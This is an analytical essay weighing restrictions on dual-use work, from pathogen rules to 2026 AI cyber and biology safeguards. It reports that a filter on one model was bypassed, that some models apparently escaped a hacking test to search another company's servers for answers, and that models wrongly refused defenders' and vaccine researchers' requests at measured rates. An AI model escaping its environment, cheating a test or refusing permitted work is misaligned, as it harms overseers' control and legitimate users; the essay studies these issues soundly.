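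The rules also affected research that had little to do with weapons. A researcher in Arizona wanted to know why valley fever, a lung disease caused by a soil fungus, had become so common there. The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* reported that laboratories had stopped sending him patient samples and begun destroying them because the new shipping rules were so burdensome. By 2015 the fungus was no longer on the list.

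Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, collected more examples of these effects from people who worked under the rules. Some institutions gave up research on select agents because of the cost of security and administration. Others took fewer trainees and visiting scientists. Some researchers switched to organisms that the rules did not cover. People whose work turned out to be exempt also lost time to reviews of dual-use research, because a committee has to read every proposal to find the few that a policy covers. Berger and colleagues did not try to estimate how common these effects were.

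Measuring what the rules prevented is just as hard. According to Morse, laboratories reported no thefts to the government between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. That is reassuring, but there may have been few attempted thefts to prevent. People with some training can also isolate many of the listed organisms from nature. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a researcher who had worked at an army laboratory for 30 years, so controls on outsiders would not have stopped the attack.

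Few of the scientists wanted to abolish the rules. In one survey, 93.4 percent of investigators said the government should regulate these agents. They more often objected that the 2005 version imposed the same controls on every listed agent, however dangerous it was. After a presidential order in 2010, the government selected 13 agents for the strictest security.

### What a filter has to achieve

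Nobody knows how many attackers the rule stopped in any of these cases, so nobody can compare that with the number of defenders it hindered. Researchers have started to measure how often AI models refuse legitimate requests, but a hypothetical example is enough to show how the comparison works.

Suppose 100 attackers and 10,000 defenders ask an AI model to help them find software flaws. A filter stops 95 of the attackers and 1,000 of the defenders. Although the filter classifies at least 90 percent of each group correctly, 91 percent of the people it stops are defenders, because defenders outnumber attackers 100 to 1.

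Let A be the average harm from one attack that the filter would have prevented, and B the average harm from blocking one defender. The filter does more good than harm only if

95 × A > 1,000 × B, or A / B > about 10.5.

So the filter is worthwhile only if one attack does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as blocking one defender. If a typical blocked defender would have prevented a fiftieth of the harm of an attack, the ratio is 50 and the filter is clearly worthwhile. If the share is a fifth, the ratio is 5 and the filter makes things worse. Whether the same filter is a good idea can therefore depend on the kind of request.

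Once a filter catches nearly all attackers, its developer can gain much more by reducing false positives than by catching the remaining attackers. In this calculation, catching all 100 attackers would lower the required ratio only from 10.5 to 10, while halving the number of blocked defenders would lower it to about 5.3.

Averages are less useful when one case could be far worse than all the others. If one of the 100 attackers could start a pandemic that killed most of humanity, A would be enormous, and accepting a great many false positives would make sense. But the 1,000 blocked defenders might include the people who would have stopped that pandemic. To avoid blocking them, the filter's developer would need to know who they were, which is the argument for managed access.

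### When users go elsewhere

The example assumes that everyone gives up when the filter stops them. Some would look for a less supervised option, such as a company in another country or a model they can run on their own computers.

Defenders whom the filter blocks may get their tool from another model, but so may attackers. Suppose 80 percent of the blocked attackers find another model, and half of the blocked defenders do. The filter then prevents only 19 attacks and blocks 500 defenders, so the required ratio rises from about 10.5 to about 26. If half of the attackers and 80 percent of the defenders find another model, the ratio falls to about 4.2.

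It isn't obvious whether defenders or attackers would find it easier to switch to another model. A hospital's security team may have to use suppliers that its lawyers have approved, a restriction criminals don't face. But a big security company could run its own model, which the least skilled attackers probably couldn't do.

This way for a rule to backfire has the least evidence from other technologies. Berger and colleagues say that American pathogen researchers may take their skills abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological* (2009) warned that tighter control of American laboratories might put domestic industry at a competitive disadvantage. Both describe what could happen, and they concern researchers and companies more than the users of a product. Dias and colleagues found that international collaboration declined for anthrax research but not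 for Ebola research, a much smaller effect than researchers leaving in large numbers.

Countries can reduce the problem by adopting the same rule, as the Wassenaar members try to do, because users then have fewer places to go. But mistakes in a shared rule are harder to correct. The Commerce Department could withdraw its own proposal, but it needed the agreement of 40 other countries to narrow the shared definition.

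### Two arguments that AI rules will misfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, contains invented stories that each illustrate a general claim about what heavy regulation would do.

One claim is that regulation will direct safety work at the wrong problems. In the story about tattooed faces, Congress passed the law before anyone had invented the technique that worries the safety researcher, so the required checks don't cover it. 1a3orn adds that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as AI safety theorists, so a legislature is unlikely to choose the right one. The pathogen laws offer some support, since about 40 percent of researchers in a survey from 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds for required security upgrades. But in the story, the manager's boss is already impatient to launch the model. Without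 the law, the company might simply have launched it sooner, and commercial pressure would still have limited the researcher's work.

1a3orn also expects regulators to favour organisations that are "legible" to the state, meaning those whose requests fit its forms. In the story about computing power, a character explains that the agency has procedures but no coherent goal because a coalition with contradictory aims created it. The figures on experienced test developers are consistent with regulators favouring legible organisations, but better products could also explain them.

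The story about a ban in the United States is a prediction that users and researchers would go elsewhere. Within one to four years, AI research would be back to where it was before the ban, but in countries that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did in the meantime would be useless because they did it on weak systems. This is possible, but it depends on other countries catching up quickly and on nothing useful happening during the delay.

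The fourth claim is that licensing would strengthen the companies that push AI capabilities hardest. In this scenario, a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. That ends the public release of powerful models, including those that independent researchers had been studying to learn how they work. The pathogen study is mild evidence against the general pattern, since research spread to more institutions after the laws, though universities receiving government grants are not much like companies competing for a market.

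1a3orn expected more than one of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed. Supporters of regulation can accept that and still think, as Kokotajlo wrote in the comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, that a world without it is "even more doomed". Another reader replied that supporters had not thought much about how regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator, might make AI more dangerous. Both points are fair. Kokotajlo's is a reason to compare the risks of regulating with those of not regulating, and supporters may have left the danger from capture out of that comparison.

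*The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* raises the more basic objection that regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous. According to the chapter's 2022 summary, this is partly because the risks are neither imminent nor probable, which makes them harder to identify. The summary adds that national rules might empower rogue nations and that an international ban would be difficult or impossible to verify. The chapter recommends subsidizing AI that is not an existential threat.

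But the official who hands out those subsidies also has to decide which AI is not an existential threat. If regulators can't tell, funders probably can't either. The best defence of the proposal is that mistakes do less harm, because a bad grant wastes some money while a bad ban can stop a whole line of research. However, a grant given by mistake to dangerous research could do much more harm than wasting money.

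A regulator could also wait until a model exists and then test what it can do, which is much easier than predicting where a line of research will lead. The claim that the risks are not imminent has also become harder to defend, at least for cyberattacks. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who has long worried about overregulation, accepted in June 2026 that there was now "a legitimate risk". His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software. Ng expects such models to favour defenders in the long run, since defenders can fix the flaws they find, but attackers may benefit first.

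Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, called a new US executive order a reasonable compromise. The order set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share their models with the government, along with more work on cyber defence. Ng still thinks that no regulation is often better than over-regulation, citing American states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money. The example works because the worst outcome of braiding is an infection or a case of lice, so it is little evidence about how to regulate a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

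### What happens when regulators ease off

Delay can also protect people. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The company regarded the delay as unreasonable. While the application waited, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the delay largely spared the United States.

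To judge whether approval rules usually do more good than harm, it helps to compare products for which a regulator relaxed the rules with products for which it didn't, rather than rely on one famous success. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) makes this comparison for medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence before sale, and a survey of companies put the average cost of approval at $75 million. For Class II devices, companies usually have to show equivalence to an existing product, which cost them $24 million on average and delayed them by ten months. Class I devices generally need only a registered facility.

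The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a lower regulatory class, and companies find it hard to predict when. Rogers compared devices that were moved with similar devices that were not, both before and after the change. If the two groups had followed the same trend before the move, a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the change in regulation.

Moving medical devices from Class III to Class II, as happened to some soft contact lenses, increased patent filings and FDA applications by 140 to 315 percent relative to the comparison groups. The number of companies entering the field for the first time rose by 600 percent. Serious adverse events did not rise by a statistically significant amount. This is strong evidence that a demanding approval process can suppress useful products, including some that companies never submit, which a count of refusals would miss.

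Moving from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on innovation. The number of new companies rose by 72 percent, and the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent. Serious adverse events also fell, even though the change removed a safety requirement. Rogers's explanation is that companies could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA's rules, so they had more to fear from lawsuits and put more effort into safety. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, as one would expect if small ones could escape a big claim by going bankrupt.

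These were established devices that the FDA had judged suitable for lighter regulation. Rogers found that timing mattered. Easing the rules while people are still learning how a type of device can fail may encourage innovation but also raise the risk. Software that compares DNA orders with a list of known pathogens is arguably mature enough for lighter rules, but the most capable new AI models are not, because their developers are still finding out what they can do.

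Liability is also a poor substitute for approval when the possible harm is extremely large. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so once the harm exceeds that amount, a larger disaster doesn't increase what the company could lose in court. After an existential catastrophe, there might be no court and nobody left to sue.

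## Cyber defence: what AI restrictions cost defenders in 2026

Cybersecurity is where AI restrictions have most visibly hindered protective work, and it is one of the few fields where people can count what that work achieves. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged its new model, Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. It instead gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, is an example of managed access, which means giving a restricted capability only to vetted users.

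*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which they then fixed. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone with an up-to-date browser. An older Claude model had helped the engineers find 22 security-sensitive bugs two Firefox versions earlier. The newer model isn't necessarily twelve times as good, because the later search may have been larger. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos Preview on its own code and found two abilities that attackers also want. The model could combine several minor bugs into a serious one and write a short program to check whether the attack would work.

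Managed access leaves most defenders out. Roughly 200 organisations have Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. In May, Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks without the model that this was "no excuse for doing nothing", as World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026) reported. The restriction also failed to keep out unauthorised outsiders, who reached the model in April with information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

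### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, had strict filters on cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government.

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this applied anywhere in the world, even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, as it said that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access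 to Fable 5* (2026).

The order was too broad. The danger was that hostile hackers might misuse the models, but the order covered every foreigner and every use, including ordinary programming. The government did not publish it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented. The order was also legally novel, because the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely does not count as an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

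Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks the government wanted to stop Americans from using the models too, and used export law only because it was the tool it had. He compares the order with the encryption controls of the early 1990s, when the United States treated encryption products as munitions. Americans could use products at home that companies could not freely sell abroad, until the Clinton administration relaxed many of the controls later in the decade. The comparison fits the effect on allies, because a foreign bank needs good security tools as much as an American one does, and Swire argues that weak infrastructure in allied countries also harms the United States. But the dangers are less alike, since Mythos can help someone break into a computer, while encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, though it can also hide criminals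 and spies.

The government said it was worried because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's filters. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official described the controls as a last resort after hours of "begging".

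The White House may have had a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the filters. If this was the main concern, most of the later argument over the severity of Amazon's discovery is irrelevant.

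The best case for the order is that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so only filters and other safeguards kept the public from using one of the best hacking tools in the world. Officials had just seen someone bypass one of these safeguards, and they could not be sure the next bypass would be as minor. However, testers had by then spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a general way to unlock its hacking abilities.

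### What defenders lost in 18 days

Within two days, 54 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). The number later passed 100 (SC Media, *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same kind of work.

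Each of these complaints weakens the other. If comparable models were available, the order did little to hinder either attackers or defenders. If Fable was much better than the alternatives, the order hindered both groups more.

Anthropic's tests favour the first possibility, at least for the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also noted that existing models could already do this kind of work. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask (*How Amazon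 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, which is hard to reconcile with restricting Fable because of this ability.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led the letter, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack that ran by itself. He also said Fable couldn't find all the security bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

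Fable 5 had been out for only three days when people lost access to it, already refused much security work, and had several substitutes for the tasks in dispute. Mythos 5 was harder to replace for the few organisations that lost it. Some of them could fall back on Mythos Preview, which Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos both kept. Anthropic seems to have decided case by case who could keep it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join Glasswing. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, even the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking and cyber agency, was using the latest Mythos and was affected by the order.

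On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations return to Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The order's critics cited no break-in that happened because the models were unavailable. This is weak evidence that the order did no harm, because a flaw that nobody found in June leaves no record until someone exploits it. But the demonstrated loss is small, and the argument that nothing would replace a blocked tool in time does not hold for most of the people affected.

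The order may have done more harm by making access to the tools unreliable. A hospital that builds its security around a model needs to know the model will still be available next week. Stokel-Walker suggests that companies outside the United States may turn to weaker tools or Chinese ones. This is plausible, but 18 days is too short a time to confirm it.

The order continued to affect defenders after it ended. To get Fable back, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, accepting that it would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the technique had produced only "routine defensive cybersecurity work", so the new filter mostly blocks harmless work. The damage is limited because Fable passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8,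 one of the models that could do everything in Amazon's report. Defenders and attackers will therefore often get their answer anyway.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face in July, but no government order was involved. Five days after Hugging Face first reported the break-in, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried it out. They had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

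Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 events and needed to know what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, so the commercial models' filters blocked them. The security team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anybody can download and run. They ran it on the company's own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company, and it did in hours what would usually take days.

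In this case a replacement existed and worked. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a blog post from the security company Cisco, claims that switching to it delayed the response, but Hugging Face mentions no delay in its account. Bianco argues more convincingly that the case was unusual, because hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business and few hospitals or water companies could set one up in the middle of an attack.

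Hugging Face reported its experience to the developers concerned and advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It does not see the episode as an argument against safeguards, and that seems right. A filter that treats investigators and attackers alike would also block an attacker who pasted in the same commands, and one investigation does not show how many attackers the filter has blocked.

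Still, in this incident the safeguards hindered only the defenders. OpenAI was testing its models' most dangerous capabilities, so it had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters that its customers face. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that uneven access to models harms security. The case is strong but unusual, since few attackers have an AI company's unreleased prototype. The more common problem is that attackers can use open-weight models that have weaker restrictions or whose safety training they have removed, while many defenders can use only approved suppliers.

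After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved security teams more help from its models. This is a sensible remedy, but a team that has to apply during an emergency is in much the same position as the laboratories that waited for permission to test for COVID-19.

### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common these refusals are, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent.

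The rate varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 percent of the rest, but the words themselves only partly explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained small programs to predict which prompts a model would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from a list of attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while predictions from a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models were apparently responding to how much a request resembled a harmful one, and a defender's request often resembles one closely.

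Students who said they were authorised, for example by writing that they were on the defending "blue team", were refused more often than everyone else, at 21.8 percent against 11.6 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with attackers, who use them as a trick. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. One passage in the paper suggests that they reran only the refused prompts. If so, some of the fall could be chance, because a model may answer a prompt on the second attempt even if its wording hasn't changed.

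A model should not accept every claim of authorisation, since an attacker can easily make the same claim. But treating the claim as a bad sign is a mistake, because honest defenders will naturally mention that they are authorised. The practical solution is for the developer to check a user's identity outside the conversation, as Glasswing and OpenAI's programme do.

The 12.2 percent figure comes from a program that searched each reply for typical phrases of refusal. Campbell and colleagues checked the program by reading 200 replies. It counted 100 refusals in that sample, and the human readers counted 70. Since the two agreed on 160 replies, about 35 of the program's refusals were false alarms, and it missed about 5 real ones. They conclude that their rates are upper bounds. However, the program flagged a far higher share of replies in the sample than in the full set. If the same error rates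 apply to the full set, the program wrongly counted about 102 refusals and missed about 105, so correcting both errors would hardly change the total.

The refusal rates for individual tasks are less reliable. One phrase the program searched for was "could be used for", so a helpful explanation of malware that "could be used for" stealing passwords would count as a refusal. That would especially inflate the figure for malware analysis.

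Some of the refusals were also reasonable. One student wanted a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. It was meant for training a team, but an attacker could use the same program. Students who were refused could also rephrase the request or do the work by hand. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusals with its competition score but reported no result, so the study doesn't show that refusals made anyone defend worse. They argue that refusals will be a bigger problem for AI agents working alone, which may fail without anyone noticing.

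All three models date from 2024, and developers have changed their approach since. Anthropic now runs separate filter programs alongside its models and deliberately sets them to block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It set a much wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. The study found no refusals for log analysis, but two years later commercial models refused to analyse logs for Hugging Face that contained real attack code. Developers have also loosened restrictions for users they have vetted. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Ordinary defenders may therefore face more refusals than the students did, while approved defenders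 may face fewer.

### Open access or a head start

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that developers should give everybody their best cyber models and watch for abuse. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Attackers are unlikely to depend on a service whose staff can monitor and block them, and they can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind the leading ones. On this view, restricting the leading models mostly keeps them from people who follow the rules.

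Those few months are also the best argument for managed access. Suppose open-weight models will match a new model's hacking ability in six months. If the developer gives the model only to defenders, they have six months to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. If it releases the model to everyone, both sides start together, although Saxe would expect monitoring to hold attackers back. The head start helps only defenders who are in the programme or who use software that its members repair. A small bank running its own old software would get no help from it before the new attacks began.

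Saxe also wrote on 1 July, before the Hugging Face break-in, that AI had so far mostly made existing kinds of attack easier, and that the crisis predicted by supporters of restriction had not arrived. In late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell tools to defenders, but if the warning is right, delaying those tools by a few months could matter a great deal.

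### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until somebody fixes it. Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web. Somebody has to confirm each one and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Mozilla, which has a paid security team, fixed its 271, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. For those programs, AI could easily find flaws faster than people fix them.

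Restricting AI's search for software flaws can do less harm when maintainers already have a backlog of repairs. A group that could fix 200 flaws a month and had 4,800 waiting would have two years of work. If a rule stopped AI from finding new flaws for a month, the group would still fix just as many. The rule would still do harm if that month's search would have found a flaw serious enough to fix first. It would do more harm if it also stopped the maintainers from using AI to write and test repairs, as a shutdown of the whole model does.

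A long queue of unrepaired flaws is dangerous because anyone who steals the list gets thousands of flaws to exploit, and attackers with good models can find many of the same ones independently. Where such a queue exists, more people to repair software would probably help defenders more than a slightly better model for finding flaws.

### The dispute over cryptography research

Flaws in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret, are even harder to repair. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. Neither attack affected any system in use.

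The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote, in a passage reposted by Willison (2026), that this is a very good time to learn which of the encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers are weak, because the world is now replacing its older encryption with them. The HAWK attack is also easy to confirm. Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run it against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The AES result takes more expert attention to check.

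In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request came after the companies made unpublished breakthroughs, though they had not broken RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption. Faisal wrote the day after the Times report that neither the agency nor either company had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

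It isn't clear whether the NSA ever restricted AI. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime, but two days later the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The effects of a pause are still worth working out, because attackers and defenders would not lose equally.

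A pause at two American companies would not stop anyone else from making the same discovery. Suppose replacing a cipher normally takes 36 months, and a hostile government will discover how to break it in month 24. If American companies stop looking, nobody knows to hurry, and people's secrets are exposed for 12 months. If the companies find the weakness now and quietly warn the people who can replace the cipher, the work might take 20 months and finish before the government's discovery. If they publish the attack immediately, attackers can use it for those 20 months.

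With these made-up dates, quiet research is best and a pause is better than immediate publication. This ranking changes if the hostile government would never have found the weakness alone but could steal it from the companies. The case for research is much simpler for a new method such as HAWK, because hardly anyone depends on it yet and finding a weakness early lets people choose another method before they have to replace anything.

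### How much of this is existential risk

Cyberattacks rarely come close to the threshold for an existential catastrophe. An attack that shut down a country's banks and power stations for a month could kill many people, but the country would rebuild. Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of existential risk had no separate entry for cyberattacks.

Cyber defence matters to existential risk mostly because it can help keep powerful AI models from being stolen or escaping human control. A thief who broke into an AI company could steal a powerful model and remove its safeguards, and a model trying to escape would probably need to break into other computers to copy itself. Of these cases, the Hugging Face incident is the closest to an existential danger because the models involved left the computers where their developer had put them and broke into another company's, though only to cheat on a test. The leading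 commercial models then would not help investigators find out what those models had done. A delay of a few hours could matter much more with a more capable and more hostile model.

The June order's effect on Anthropic's own staff probably matters more to existential risk than users losing Fable for 18 days. Its wording also barred the company's foreign employees from both models, and they got an exemption for Mythos 5 only after two weeks. Some of them presumably work on making such models safe. A similar order that lasted a year could keep many of the people best placed to study a dangerous model from using it, while leaving the existing copy in place.

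## Biology: vaccine research and the limits placed on AI

A scientist designing a vaccine needs to know which changes would let a virus escape the immune system, so that the vaccine also works against the changed virus. Someone designing a weapon would want the same information. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models trained on proteins to predict which variants would spread well and evade immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A developer can't remove the dangerous use of such a model and keep the protective one, because both depend on the same prediction. Mistakes are also hard to reverse, because a virus copies itself as it spreads.

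It is less clear how much AI would help an attacker today. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks. But a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A lack of practical laboratory skill therefore still seems to be a barrier, though the laboratory study used models that are now more than a year old.

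Several AI companies released their 2025 models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

### One vaccine question, three models

After a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease that rats spread in West Africa, Nigeria's federal government asked researchers to develop vaccines. One scientist who responded works in a laboratory that builds vaccines from phages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The scientist asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance on choosing fragments of the Lassa virus that would help the immune system recognise it.

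ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped much more. The scientist designed the fragments with its help and reported being ready to attach them to phages for testing, in an account published in 2026. The scientist supports biosecurity safeguards but asked what a refusal achieves if another model answers the same question.

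This is one person's account, without the exact prompts or model versions. It shows that safeguards can get in the way of vaccine research that a government has asked for. It doesn't show how often this happens or that the refusals delayed the vaccine, since DeepSeek gave the scientist advice instead. That advice may also have been poor. The scientist had not yet tested the fragments, and a bad choice could waste months of laboratory work. Lassa fever is very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, but scientists would use similar methods against a virus that did.

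### How well models tell dangerous questions from harmless ones

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both kinds of error across many models. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions for the benchmark, in three sets:

- 249 dangerous questions, which a model should refuse for almost everyone, such as how to obtain live high-risk viruses.
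- 149 questions about dual-use research, which a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified scientists.
- 144 harmless questions, which a model should always answer. Sixty of these are on topics close to the line, such as vaccines and disease surveillance.

Between April and July 2026, the researchers put each question ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Three of those models also judged, by majority vote, whether a reply contained what the user had asked for. In the table, a missed refusal is an answer to a dangerous or dual-use question, and a wrongful refusal is a refusal to answer a harmless one.

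| Model | Missed refusals | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.20 (May) | 19.8% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 32.8% | about 2% or less |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 52.9% | about 2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 94.4% | close to 0% |

Missed refusals were much more common than wrongful ones. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions, while no open-weight model refused even half of the questions it should have. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of those 398 questions, which fits the Nigerian scientist's experience. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. However, the benchmark did not test whether the answers were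 correct, so some may be useless to an attacker.

The wrongful refusals matter more for vaccine research than the overall rates suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144 harmless questions, mostly on borderline topics. Marshall and colleagues take this as a sign that its safeguards are too strict on those topics, rather than across biology as a whole. But the borderline topics include vaccines, treatments, diagnosis and epidemiology. If all the refusals were among the 60 questions on these topics, the model refused more than half of them.

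Some refusals that the benchmark counts as correct may also deny answers to working scientists. The researchers did not tell the models that the user was a verified scientist, so a model could get full marks only by refusing all 149 questions about dual-use research. Some of the restricted questions concern the Lassa virus, and immune escape is one of the topics on which models should refuse almost everyone. ChatGPT and Claude may have responded as the benchmark recommends, depending on how the Nigerian scientist worded the request.

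A developer can make a model stricter without making it less useful. Between May and July, changes to the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its refusal rate on dangerous and dual-use questions from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, but the model still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points. Scientists and regulators therefore can't rely on test results that are even a few weeks old.

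### Checking the scientist

If a model can't tell from a question whether the person asking means harm, someone can check who that person is. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed giving unfiltered models only to trusted people. His example of a legitimate user, in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, was "a researcher at the MIT biology department". Such a person is much easier to verify than a scientist at a small laboratory unknown abroad.

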